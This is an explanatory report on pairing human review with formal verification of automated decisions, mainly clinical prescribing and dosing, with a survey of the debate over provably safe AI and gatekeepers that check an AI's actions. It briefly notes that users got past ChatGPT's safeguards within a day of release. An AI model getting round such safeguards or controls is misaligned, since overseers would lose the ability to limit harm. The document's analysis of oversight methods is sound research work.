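# Combining human oversight with formal verification of automated decisions in high-stakes settings

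## What human review and formal verification each check

An automated decision is an output of an AI system or program that takes effect unless someone stops it. A clinic might use one to renew a prescription, and a benefits office might use one to settle a claim. When a mistake could do serious harm, an organisation can check the decision in two ways. In human review, a person with authority to change the outcome examines the decision before or after it takes effect. In formal verification, a computer uses mathematical logic to prove that a system, or a single decision, satisfies a set of written rules. The two methods catch different mistakes, which is the main reason to combine them.

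### Three patients and one rule

Metformin, a drug for type 2 diabetes, can raise the risk of lactic acidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) in people whose kidneys work badly. Doctors measure kidney function by eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), which they calculate from a blood test and details such as age and sex. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. The FDA (2016), the US drug regulator, revised metformin's labelling to tell prescribers to stop the drug if a patient's eGFR falls below 30.

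In a hypothetical clinic, an AI system proposes metformin renewals and a program checks each proposal against one rule: no renewal when eGFR is below 30. Three patients ask for a renewal on the same morning.

One has a recorded eGFR of 28. The AI system proposes a renewal anyway, and the check blocks it.

Another patient's eGFR is also 28, but someone typed 82 when copying the laboratory result into the record. The check passes the renewal because 82 is above 30, and the patient keeps taking a drug they should have stopped.

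The last patient's recorded eGFR of 65 is correct, but the patient has been vomiting since yesterday. The program has no rule about vomiting, so this renewal passes too.

There is a medical rule about vomiting, but the clinic didn't include it in the program. The Scottish Government's *Medication Sick Day Guidance* (2026), a card for patients, lists metformin among the drugs to stop temporarily after two or more episodes of vomiting or diarrhoea, as agreed beforehand with a health professional. Patients usually restart after 24 to 48 hours of eating and drinking normally. The vomiting patient may therefore need advice to stop the tablets for a few days rather than a refusal, but the program can only renew or block.

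A pharmacist probably wouldn't have done better with the recorded 28, because comparing two numbers is easy and software does it consistently. With the mistyped 82, a pharmacist whose screen shows only that number has the same wrong information as the program. But if the pharmacist scrolls back and finds a 31 from last autumn and a 34 from the year before, the 82 will look absurd. A pharmacist who talks to the patient will also hear about the vomiting, which one who reads only the record may not.

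A human reviewer can draw on information from outside the record and is free to doubt what is in it. Without these advantages, human review mostly repeats the machine check, more slowly. The program's approval may also discourage the pharmacist from scrolling back. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it.

The clinic could turn some of the pharmacist's suspicion into a rule, such as escalating a renewal to a person whenever eGFR has at least doubled since the last reading. That rule would catch a 28 mistakenly entered as 82, but not one entered as 38.

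### What a proof establishes

Formal verification starts from a specification, the exact, machine-readable statement of the rules that a decision must satisfy. The clinic's specification is one line:

renew → eGFR ≥ 30

The rule allows renewal only if eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is at least 30. A solver, such as Z3 from Microsoft Research, is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Given this rule, the recorded fact "eGFR = 28" and the proposal "renew", a solver finds that they cannot all be true, so the proposal breaks the rule. If the recorded value were 82, the solver would find no conflict, whatever the patient's actual kidney function.

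The developers of seL4, an operating-system core and one of the best-known pieces of verified software, warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that must hold for the proofs to apply, including that the hardware works correctly, and adds that people must validate assumptions about the physical world by other means. For the clinic, the main assumption is that the number in the record describes the patient. Even an accurately copied eGFR is only an estimate, and according to a joint guideline from the Association of British Clinical Diabetologists and UK Kidney Association, it has limitations, especially in people at extremes of body weight.

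Verified software has failed in much the same way. *MutDafny* (2025) cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software and prove properties of it. The proof tool proved all 49,280 required statements, but the software still contained defects. In a program for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the procedure for making encryption keys. The proofs still succeeded because nobody had stated the order of the fields as a property to prove. The mistake surfaced only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with someone else's implementation.

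That defect resembles the case of the vomiting patient, where the rules did not cover the symptom that mattered. The coverage of the written rules is the share of possible errors they can express, and a proof does not help with errors outside it. The mistyped 82 is instead an extraction error, because the clinic's rule covers low kidney function but the checker received a wrong fact. Outdated or incomplete records can also cause extraction errors. More rules would help with vomiting, provided someone records it, but the clinic mainly needs better data to prevent errors like the 82.

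A proof can still be very reliable for the code it covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a verified file-compression program, with about 105 million automated test runs. The runs found no memory faults in the verified code. They did find two bugs elsewhere, one in a file-reading component that nobody had verified and one in the underlying software, which was assumed to be correct in the proofs.

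Somebody still has to decide whether the specification is right. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can finally settle this, because the intention it has to match exists only in the user's mind. Philipp likewise thinks the person's main remaining job is to compare the specification with the standard it is supposed to capture. Formal verification therefore moves much of the human judgment to an earlier stage, when people write and approve the rules.

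### The model, the program and the single decision

A vendor who advertises "verified AI" could have verified any of three things, and a buyer should ask which.

It could be the AI model itself. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the task as follows. Treat the neural network as a function f, choose a set X of permitted inputs and a property ψ, and prove

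for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice the software searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If no counterexample can exist, the property is proved. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that no small change to a correctly classified input, up to a chosen size, alters the network's answer. For the clinic, this might mean that tiny changes in a patient's recorded weight never flip the proposal. Such a proof does not show that the proposal is right for patients who are quite different.

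Neural network verification is an active field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams whose tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Two obstacles limit the use of verification here. It is often unclear what "correct" means for a neural network, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, and large models are hard to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which is about vehicles, drones and robots, describes severe difficulties of both scale and specification when engineers apply verification directly to large general-purpose models. It recommends proving things about the more tractable components and interfaces around the model.

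The program that applies the rules is one such component. The claim to prove would be that the clinic's program blocks renewal for every eGFR value below 30 that anyone could enter. A proof of this rules out ordinary programming mistakes, such as a reversed comparison, and it holds regardless of how the AI model works. People have completed such proofs for far more complicated programs, including seL4 and lean-zip.

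Formal verification can also check a single decision, such as a proposal for one patient based on the recorded facts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind. According to its documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service compares an AI system's text with a customer's policy and returns a finding such as VALID or INVALID. The documentation notes that VALID applies only to what the policy's variables capture. A student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note might therefore be found VALID if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also uses AI models to translate ordinary language into logic, and that translation can be wrong even when the reasoning that follows is correct.

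For the metformin clinic, checking each decision looks like the best place to start, with a proof about the rule program as a reason to trust the check. The AI model can then stay unverified, because the check blocks a bad proposal whatever model it came from, as long as the rules can express what is bad about it and the facts are right.

### Other checks called verification

People use the word "verification" for several weaker things, some of which are very useful.

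An ordinary rule check can be a line of code that blocks a renewal if eGFR is below 30. For a single threshold and a known value, a solver always gives the same result, so it is unnecessary. A solver is useful when rules interact or facts are missing. The line of code computes one answer for one set of inputs, while a solver can determine whether any possible value of a missing eGFR would make the renewal forbidden, or whether two rules could ever require opposite actions for the same patient.

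Statistical testing means running the system on many cases and counting the mistakes. The clinic could feed it 5,000 old renewals and compare the results with what specialists decided. As Lahiri points out, tests cover finitely many inputs, while proofs cover all possible ones. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that machine-learning systems are validated mainly by testing, and that this significantly limits confidence in them compared with systems that allow formal verification. But if the 5,000 cases include vomiting patients, the comparison with specialists will expose the missing rule, which no proof from the existing rules could do. Other fields could usefully copy Philipp's practice of using "proven" only for machine-checked proofs, "validated" for other automatic checks and "tested" for trials against independent software.

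A second AI model can also review the first one's work. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) reports results from chip design, where an AI system wrote precise claims about how a chip should behave in order to expose planted bugs. Of the 167 claims that reached formal verification, 71 qualified and 86 were false alarms. The formal check compared each claim with a reference design and rejected every false alarm automatically. On these figures, it would be unwise to let the AI's opinion settle anything by itself. But most of the false alarms accurately stated requirements in the chip's documentation that the reference design did not implement. The AI system had found real contradictions, and the formal check rejected them because it used the reference design as the standard of correctness.

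A second model at the clinic could be valuable in the same way, by finding "vomiting since Tuesday" in a nurse's free-text note, which the rule program can't use. That is a good reason to escalate the renewal to a person. If the second model also finds a renewal fine, that is much weaker evidence, since both models may have made the same mistake.

### Review before, during and after

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene where necessary to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, a pharmacist who approves two hundred renewals a day provides effective oversight only if they would not have approved unsafe ones.

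Having a person examine each decision before it takes effect is usually called human in the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of a researcher who confirms each candidate an AI system selects for a clinical trial. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines the term more loosely, as a capability for human intervention. A clinic could meet that definition without anyone reviewing a decision, so the stricter one is more useful here.

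Human on the loop means the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the ones it cannot handle to staff. At the clinic, renewals would go out automatically, and a pharmacist would monitor them and could stop a single renewal or switch off the whole system.

An audit happens after the decision has taken effect. Gaube and colleagues have a senior radiologist audit decisions in a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes a related form of review on online platforms, where EU law brings qualified staff into content moderation only after an initial decision that may be fully automated. An audit comes too late for the vomiting patient. It could find the mistyped 82 and prevent the next such error, but only if the auditor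 checks the laboratory's original report, because the clinic's record contains the same mistake.

### Speed, error rates and accountability

Any arrangement of these checks has costs, and three measures capture most of what matters.

Speed is the time from the AI system's proposal to a final outcome, including any wait for a person. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that human review can cause delays that matter in emergencies. Machine checks also take time, and AWS tells customers to expect longer delays as they add variables to a policy. A metformin renewal can usually wait until the afternoon without harm.

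Error rates have to cover both false passes and false flags. A false pass is a wrong decision that the machine check accepts, as happened with the mistyped 82 and the vomiting patient. A false flag is a correct decision that the check rejects or sends to a person. Suppose a patient's eGFR dropped to 28 during an illness and has since recovered, but the clinic's record still holds the old figure. The check will block a renewal that should have gone through. Neither rate means much without the other, because a check that blocks every decision has no false passes.

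Accountability concerns who must explain a decision and answer for the harm if it was wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of a "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for failures that began in an opaque system, and they argue that adding a person to the process doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the case of the mistyped 82, for example, one person typed the wrong number, another approved a rule that trusts the record, and a pharmacist may have clicked "approve" on a screen that showed nothing suspicious. A log of the machine check can establish which rule the program applied and which number it used, but the clinic has to decide in advance whose job it is to question the number.

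## Dividing a decision between machine proof and human judgment

The decision to renew a prescription depends on facts about the patient, rules for what follows from those facts, and someone's judgment about whatever the rules don't cover. In the metformin clinic, the mistyped kidney result was a wrong fact, while the vomiting was something the rules didn't cover. Machine proof helps a great deal with the rules, a little with the facts and almost not at all with the judgment, so it makes sense to separate the three before anyone writes code.

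### How to split a decision

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer case. A surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. The clinician recorded the stage as T1bN1M0, where T describes the tumour, N the lymph nodes and M any distant spread. The clinician planned at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the EGFR mutation.

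A team could split this decision as follows.

1. Write down the conclusion with all its reasons. Here that is "give osimertinib, because surgery is complete, a node was positive and the tumour has the mutation".
2. Ask what would show each reason to be false. If the answer is a measurement, a document or another look at the patient, the reason is a fact. A pathologist could re-examine the lymph node, for example.
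3. Find the steps that a written source already settles. The staging manual turns the tumour's size and the positive node into T1b and N1, and the guideline assigns patients who have had surgery to a particular pathway. These steps are rules.
4. Treat what remains as judgment. A guideline can permit a drug without settling whether this patient, who may have other illnesses or dread the side effects, should take it for three years.
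5. Go back through the facts and look for judgments in disguise. "Fit enough for chemotherapy" may be a tick-box on a form, but two good doctors could tick it differently. The team should either define it more exactly or move it to judgment.

Software can prove that a record contradicts itself or how it relates to another record, but not that it describes the patient correctly. If the laboratory signs its results cryptographically, software can verify that the number in the clinic's record is the one the laboratory issued. That check would have caught the mistyped kidney result, but it can't establish that the blood came from the right patient.

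Rules become provable when every term has a fixed set of permitted values and the rules give an answer for every combination. A solver can then show that a conclusion follows in a particular case, or that every possible patient has a pathway. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend this kind of symbolic checking where people can specify hard constraints, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Clinical guidelines often meet the last two conditions. Meeting the first takes most of the work, because experts have to translate the guideline into logic and approve the result.

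Engineers can't prove that a clinician's judgment is correct, but they could prove that a program offers the clinician only the options the guideline permits, and that no decision in a case marked "undecided" takes effect without a named person's approval. If clinicians notice that they always settle some question the same way, they can write their answer down as a rule.

### A model that reads and rules that decide

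Lu and colleagues built a system called MedDEx (Medical Decision Execution) around a similar division. A language model reads the patient's record, a fixed program applies the guideline, and the language model then writes the treatment plan. Each guideline becomes a "rule pack":

B = (P, F, G)

P is the set of conditions the guideline asks about, such as whether surgery is complete. F contains rules for calculating further conditions, such as the cancer's stage. G is a decision graph, which is a flowchart in machine-readable form. For a record x and a language model M, the system runs four steps:

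(ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P)
s = ŝ ∪ F(e)
O = R(s)
y = M(WRITE, x, s, G_O)

First the model chooses a value for each condition (ŝ) from a fixed list and returns raw evidence (e), such as the tumour's size. The program adds whatever F can calculate from the evidence, which completes the patient's state, s. The rule executor, R, then follows the graph from its entry point, taking the branch that s determines at each node, to a set of permitted decisions, O, which is always the same for a given s. Finally the model writes the answer, y, from the part of the guideline that covers those decisions.

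In the osimertinib case, MedDEx recorded the key facts correctly and arrived at the same stage and plan as the clinician. An older system, LCAgent, missed the positive lymph node. Because MedDEx stores the result of every step, someone investigating a bad plan can tell whether the error occurred in the reading, the staging, the choice of pathway or the writing.

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on three sets of cases. The clearest success came on MEGA-CDP, which has 7,458 cases and 440 guideline decision trees. With the small model Qwen3-8B, MedDEx's conclusions agreed with the reference answers at a rate of 96.3%, against 83.2% for the model alone. With another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 92.2% and 74.3%. If the program copies the decision trees faithfully, the remaining disagreement must come from reading the records, writing the answers or scoring them.

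The gain almost vanished on MedGUIDE, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions. With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx scored 69.7%, less than half a point above MedAgents, a system in which several copies of a model play specialists and discuss the case. MedDEx used 2.0 model calls and 1.1 seconds per case, against 20.7 calls and 152.3 seconds for MedAgents. But the single model scored 68.8% with one call, so the rules improved accuracy only slightly. Lu and colleagues explain that several options often remained after the rules had run, and the language model then had to choose between them without the rules' help.

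LungCURE, the third set, contains 1,000 real lung cancer cases, each with the plan the clinician wrote. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a language model and the rule executor identical facts, including the correct stage, and had each choose one of nine treatment scenarios. The executor matched the clinician's scenario in 79.9% of cases. The best of six ways of prompting the model reached 59.5%, and asking it to reason at length or taking a vote over five attempts didn't help. This is good evidence that small models make mistakes applying rules even when they have the right facts.

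The rules also depend on accurate facts. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the rules fixed but replaced the structured facts and calculated stage with a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. Agreement with the clinicians' scenarios fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. Even the full system identified the exact stage in only 18.2% to 31.9% of cases, depending on the model and language. Calculating the stage by rule was much more accurate than having the model state it (26.9% against 8.1% in one comparison), so most of the remaining errors were probably made in extracting the facts.

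The models that read the records had only seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Current frontier models would probably read the records much better. They might also apply the rules better, which could shrink the advantage of fixed rules. Lu and colleagues did use two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft the rule code. They checked that code with structural audits, example cases and their own review, but say these checks are not independent clinical validation. MedDEx executes its rules reliably, but nobody has proved anything about the rules.

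MedDEx checks the nine lung cancer scenarios in order, and some depend on whether the tumour has a "driver" mutation that a drug can target. A proof could be useful for checking that no patient enters a pathway for driver-negative cancer without a negative test. The published list seems to fail this check. After the rules for driver-positive patients, the final rule for metastatic disease accepts anyone whose cancer has spread, and MedDEx allows driver status to be "unknown". An untested patient could therefore enter a driver-negative pathway. A solver would find this case immediately, while example tests would find it only if someone thought to include an untested patient.

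### Checking whether the facts are plausible

MedDEx mostly accepts what the model extracts. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* (Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues, 2026) describes Tucuxi-CDSS, a program that recommends drug doses based on the drug's concentration in a patient's blood. Tucuxi-CDSS is stricter about its input and checks the record before it calculates anything.

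Some of the program's checks test for contradictions, such as a blood sample dated before the treatment began or two different targets for the same concentration. No true record could contain these, so the program can reject them with certainty.

Other checks look for unlikely values. If a dosing model is valid up to the age of 80, a hospital might have the program warn above 82 and refuse above 110, where a typing mistake is more likely. When a value such as weight is missing, the program substitutes a default, usually the population median, and warns the clinician. It also compares the measured concentration with the range expected for a typical patient on the same dose. It warns if the concentration is outside the 10th to 90th percentiles and warns more strongly if it is outside the 1st to 99th.

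Even if the model describes the population perfectly, one correct measurement in five will fall outside the 10th to 90th percentiles, and a wrong measurement inside that range will pass. Narrowing the range to the 20th to 80th percentiles would catch more mistakes but flag two correct measurements in five. It therefore seems best to block a decision when the record contradicts itself, and to escalate it to a person when the record is only unusual.

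*Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imatinib* (Pétermann, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2026) compared the system with a pharmacist who heads a hospital's drug monitoring unit. Both assessed 60 simulated patients on imatinib, a cancer drug. The target for the drug's lowest concentration between doses was 1,100 to 2,000 nanograms per millilitre. The researchers had planted an error or an awkwardly timed sample in 45 cases.

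The program detected 53% of the errors and the pharmacist 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program also flagged 17% of the valid cases, while the pharmacist flagged none. The program did better at dosing. Thirteen patients were within the target range at the start, compared with 33 after the program's changes and 22 after the pharmacist's.

However, the program also moved four patients out of the target range, which the pharmacist never did. Pétermann and colleagues report five harmful outcomes against one because they include a patient who drifted out of range in both arms without a dose change. Rigamonti and colleagues blame data errors that the checks failed to catch. Pétermann and colleagues suspect chance, since other patients with the same kinds of data errors came to no harm.

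Chance is the better explanation for at least one of the four. That patient's sample came soon after a dose, but the record showed this correctly, and such samples counted as valid input for the program in the study. The simulated measurements also had a typical random error of 34%, which no check of the record can remove. With an error no larger than that, a reading of 1,500, near the middle of the target range, could come from a true concentration anywhere from about 1,120 to 2,270.

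The program's overall lead may be somewhat inflated. The researchers simulated the patients with the same mathematical model that the program used for dosing, and they compared the program with only one expert. They also applied every recommendation automatically, whereas in practice a clinician would make the final decision.

Rigamonti and colleagues note that nobody has formally verified the program's decision logic. A proof that it follows its rules would probably not have prevented the four harmful changes, because nothing suggests that the program miscalculated. It seems to have drawn reasonable conclusions from data that were wrong or too noisy.

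### What can be proved about a neural network

Researchers can also try to prove properties of the network that reads the record or scan, most often its local robustness. One way is to replace each input with a range, such as a weight of 79 to 81 kg instead of 80, and calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could then produce. If every possible final score leads to the same answer, the network is robust within those ranges.

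Another approach is to prove a limit on how quickly the output can change, known as a Lipschitz bound:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f gives the network's score and L is the limit. Suppose a clinic acts on any risk score above 0.5, and someone proves that the score never changes by more than 0.02 per kilogram of recorded weight. If a patient scores 0.6, correcting an error of less than 5 kg in the recorded weight will then leave the score above 0.5.

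*Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned online review, estimates that formal verification can handle neural networks of up to about a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. Even strong advocates of formal verification don't expect it to cover large language models. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues that AI safety requires proof, says this in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by Nora Ammann. Omohundro would instead put a "gatekeeper" between the model and the world. The gatekeeper would allow an action only if the model supplies a proof that the action meets its specification.

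Even a bigger network verifier couldn't prove that a diagnosis is right. For a network that reads chest X-rays, a proof can only relate a grid of pixel values to a word such as "pneumonia", but whether the diagnosis is right depends on the patient's lungs. If anyone could write a formula for exactly which grids of pixels come from patients with pneumonia, the hospital could use it instead of the network. Proving robustness doesn't show that the diagnosis is right either, because a network can give the same wrong answer for every slightly altered version of an image.

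Kong and colleagues use Sudoku as their test case. One neural network solved 98.3% of puzzles that resembled its training examples, but only 3.2% of a set that included puzzles with fewer starting digits. A simple program can catch every wrong answer, however, because the rules of Sudoku fully define a correct grid. A hospital, by contrast, can compare its X-ray network's answers with later test results and learn that the network is right, say, 95% of the time. As Kong and colleagues point out, an average like that can't show whether a particular answer is correct.

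### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think proof can reach much further into the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that powerful AI systems should come with three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The result could be a proof that harm never occurs in the model, or a bound on its probability, such as

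P(harm, according to the world model) ≤ 0.01.

Their main argument is that testing can't give enough confidence. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. The bridge example supports the use of theory more strongly than the use of proof, since engineers also rely on measured materials and generous safety margins.

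Max Tegmark and Omohundro had made a similar case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their examples included DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain faults, but a broken transistor could still have ruined the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of it.

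Dickson is equally doubtful about world models and specifications. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of the body as its starting point. Writing a specification for something like misinformation is no easier, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

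Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replies that a world model can be vague, as long as the limits it states are true. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that may be enough for the proof. For the virus, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and block it if so. This method would wrongly block more viruses, including some useful gene therapies, in order to avoid passing dangerous ones.

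Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of DNA sequences and that a DNA synthesizer make only those. This divides the decision well because the board judges which sequences are safe, and the machine has to follow only one rule, which engineers can verify.

Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe rightly points out in a reply to the post that the 2024 paper allows specifications that include probabilities.

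In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers the biology far beyond current science. A commenter on Ammann's essay, who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, calls the whole programme "vaporware" and complains that advocates talk about simple, closed settings when they argue that proof is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. That criticism seems fair. The commenter also argues that nobody with a real guarantee would need to monitor the system afterwards. This is less convincing, because a guarantee depends on its world model, and monitoring is how people would find out that the model was wrong.

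The two sides disagree less about clinical decisions than they seem to. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and much of medicine depends on what individual patients do, including whether they take their tablets. A vague but true model is still useful when a safe limit is available, such as a maximum dose. It would not have helped the imatinib patients, because a range wide enough to allow for the measurement noise extends beyond the target.

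Funding has since moved towards software. A programme based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally concentrated on controlling physical systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. It attributes the change mainly to AI improving faster than expected, so it does not concede Dickson's argument. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan from May 2026, makes cybersecurity the initial focus but keeps power grids among the intended uses.

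### Six decisions compared

The table starts with the decisions that proof can largely settle and ends with one where it settles very little. The second column lists what someone could prove, whether or not anyone has done so.

| Decision | What someone could prove | Facts that need other evidence | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let data through a firewall | The program forwards only what its rules permit, whatever data arrives | The hardware works and nobody has stolen a password | Which connections to permit |
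| Make a DNA sequence | The control software accepts only sequences on the approved list | Nobody has tampered with the machine | Which sequences are safe enough to approve |
| Choose a lung cancer pathway | The pathway follows from the recorded facts, and every permitted combination of facts leads to one | The tumour's size, its spread and its mutations | Whether the treatment suits this patient |
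| Change an imatinib dose | The dose is available, the dates are consistent and the model predicts a concentration within the target range | When the sample was taken and the patient's true concentration | Whether to disturb a stable patient's treatment |
| Balance a power grid | In a model of the grid, the controller stays within safe limits or exceeds them with at most a stated probability | The model and the sensor readings match the real grid | How much risk of a blackout to accept |
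| Diagnose bleeding from a head scan | Small changes to the image don't alter the answer, if the network is small enough to verify | Whether the patient is bleeding | How to interpret a doubtful scan and what to do next |

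## Writing the rules formally and having experts approve them

The metformin clinic's specification has one line, and a pharmacist can check it at a glance. A specification for lung cancer or housing benefit may contain dozens of rules, and software will apply a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. Getting from a guideline to rules that an expert can sensibly approve takes seven steps:

1. Choose the source text.
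2. Fix the vocabulary, which is the list of facts the rules may mention.
3. Translate each sentence into logic.
4. Look for contradictions and gaps.
5. Generate test cases.
6. Have named experts approve the result.
7. Record the version.

Few teams will finish the list in one pass, because contradictions between rules often come from the source text.

### Choosing the source and the vocabulary

The team should pick one edition of one document and mark only the passages that decide something about an individual patient. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn cancer guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England and Wales, into executable rules. One sentence that produced no rule asks every cancer alliance to have a system of rapid access to PET-CT scanning.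 This is an instruction to managers, and facts about a patient can't show whether it has been followed.

When a language model translates guidelines into formal rules, each passage should keep its headings, because they can show which patients a recommendation covers. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026), a language model translated twelve Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. An expert in both medicine and data science audited 565 of the resulting rules and found about 80% correct. In 63 of the 111 faulty rules, the model had lost the context, so that a recommendation from a subsection on type 2 diabetes, for example, could become a rule for all patients.

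Each entry in the vocabulary needs a name, a set of permitted values and a definition exact enough that two people would fill it in the same way. The clinic might define "eGFR" as "the most recent laboratory result, no more than twelve months old". A fixed vocabulary lets people combine or compare rules written by different authors. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, needed 85 variables to express 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

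The team also has to decide what a missing fact means. Gupta and colleagues wrote their rules in answer set programming, a logic language that can treat anything absent from the record as false. One NICE recommendation is to offer a CT scan to people with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. If nobody recorded whether a patient has jaundice, the program treats the patient as not having it. A clinic that treated a blank "liver disease" field the same way would renew drugs for patients nobody had asked about liver disease.

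*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every condition one of four values: supported, contradicted, both, or unknown. When the vocabulary can't express a condition faithfully, the system keeps it in words instead of forcing it into the nearest term. The clinic could escalate renewals that depend on such conditions to a pharmacist.

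### One sentence with two readings

Suppose the clinic's protocol contains this sentence: "A pharmacist must review patients with an eGFR below 45 and heart failure or liver disease." It has two reasonable translations:

A: review ↔ eGFR < 45 ∧ (heart failure ∨ liver disease)
B: review ↔ (eGFR < 45 ∧ heart failure) ∨ liver disease

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "exactly when". For a patient with liver disease, no heart failure and a healthy eGFR of 80, the renewal goes through without a review under reading A, but a pharmacist has to review it under reading B.

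Nobody needs to think of this patient in advance. A solver can search for any patient on whom A and B give different answers, and it will find that they differ exactly when

liver disease ∧ eGFR ≥ 45.

Heart failure is no longer part of the question, so the clinician only has to decide whether a pharmacist should review patients with liver disease even when their kidneys work well. Any clinician can answer that without reading formal logic.

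*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compared formal versions of the same legal provision by finding cases on which they disagreed. Nine language models each formalized ten EU provisions, including parts of the data protection regulation and the AI Act. Another model matched the concepts the versions shared, and a solver listed the smallest combinations of facts on which two versions disagreed. For each provision, a language model then converted up to 25 of these combinations into short scenarios for a lawyer to judge. Versions with very similar structures still disagreed on many cases, so comparing two versions by eye isn't enough.

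The models split evenly on whether the AI Act prohibits a law enforcement system that uses biometric data to categorise people by race, and legal commentators disagree too. A better translator can't settle such a question, so someone with authority has to choose a reading, and the choice can matter a great deal. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), Coppola found that, on the 2022 data, different deputies are elected under competing readings of Italy's electoral law.

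The matching is a weak point of this method. If the model wrongly treats two different concepts as the same, the solver may report a disagreement that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Vernie and Grabmair chose the model that matched most consistently, but they had no way to measure whether its matches were right.

### How well language models translate guidelines

Autoformalization means translating ordinary language into formal logic automatically, usually with a language model. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 first list the medical terms in a guideline, then list the relations between them (such as "offer" and "have"), and finally write the rules. It produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer.

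Three clinicians independently compared each rule with the original recommendation and judged only 54.8% of the lung cancer rules correct. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one stage scored 58.2%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The pancreatic cancer rules were better, probably because the worked examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic guidelines.

Most mistakes were omissions, and the model rarely invented anything. It dropped words such as "urgent" and couldn't express that a scan should happen before doctors drain the bile duct. This matters for reviewers because people notice a strange extra condition more easily than a missing one.

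Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions from oncologists. On average, 89% of the recommendations the program made were correct, and it made 77% of those it should have made. They attribute most of the errors to patient facts that the model had missed or added. But the program missed recommendation 1.1.5 for all seven patients it applied to, which looks more like a faulty rule, or a mismatch between the wording of the rule and the facts, than seven separate errors. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so similar faults may remain in the others.

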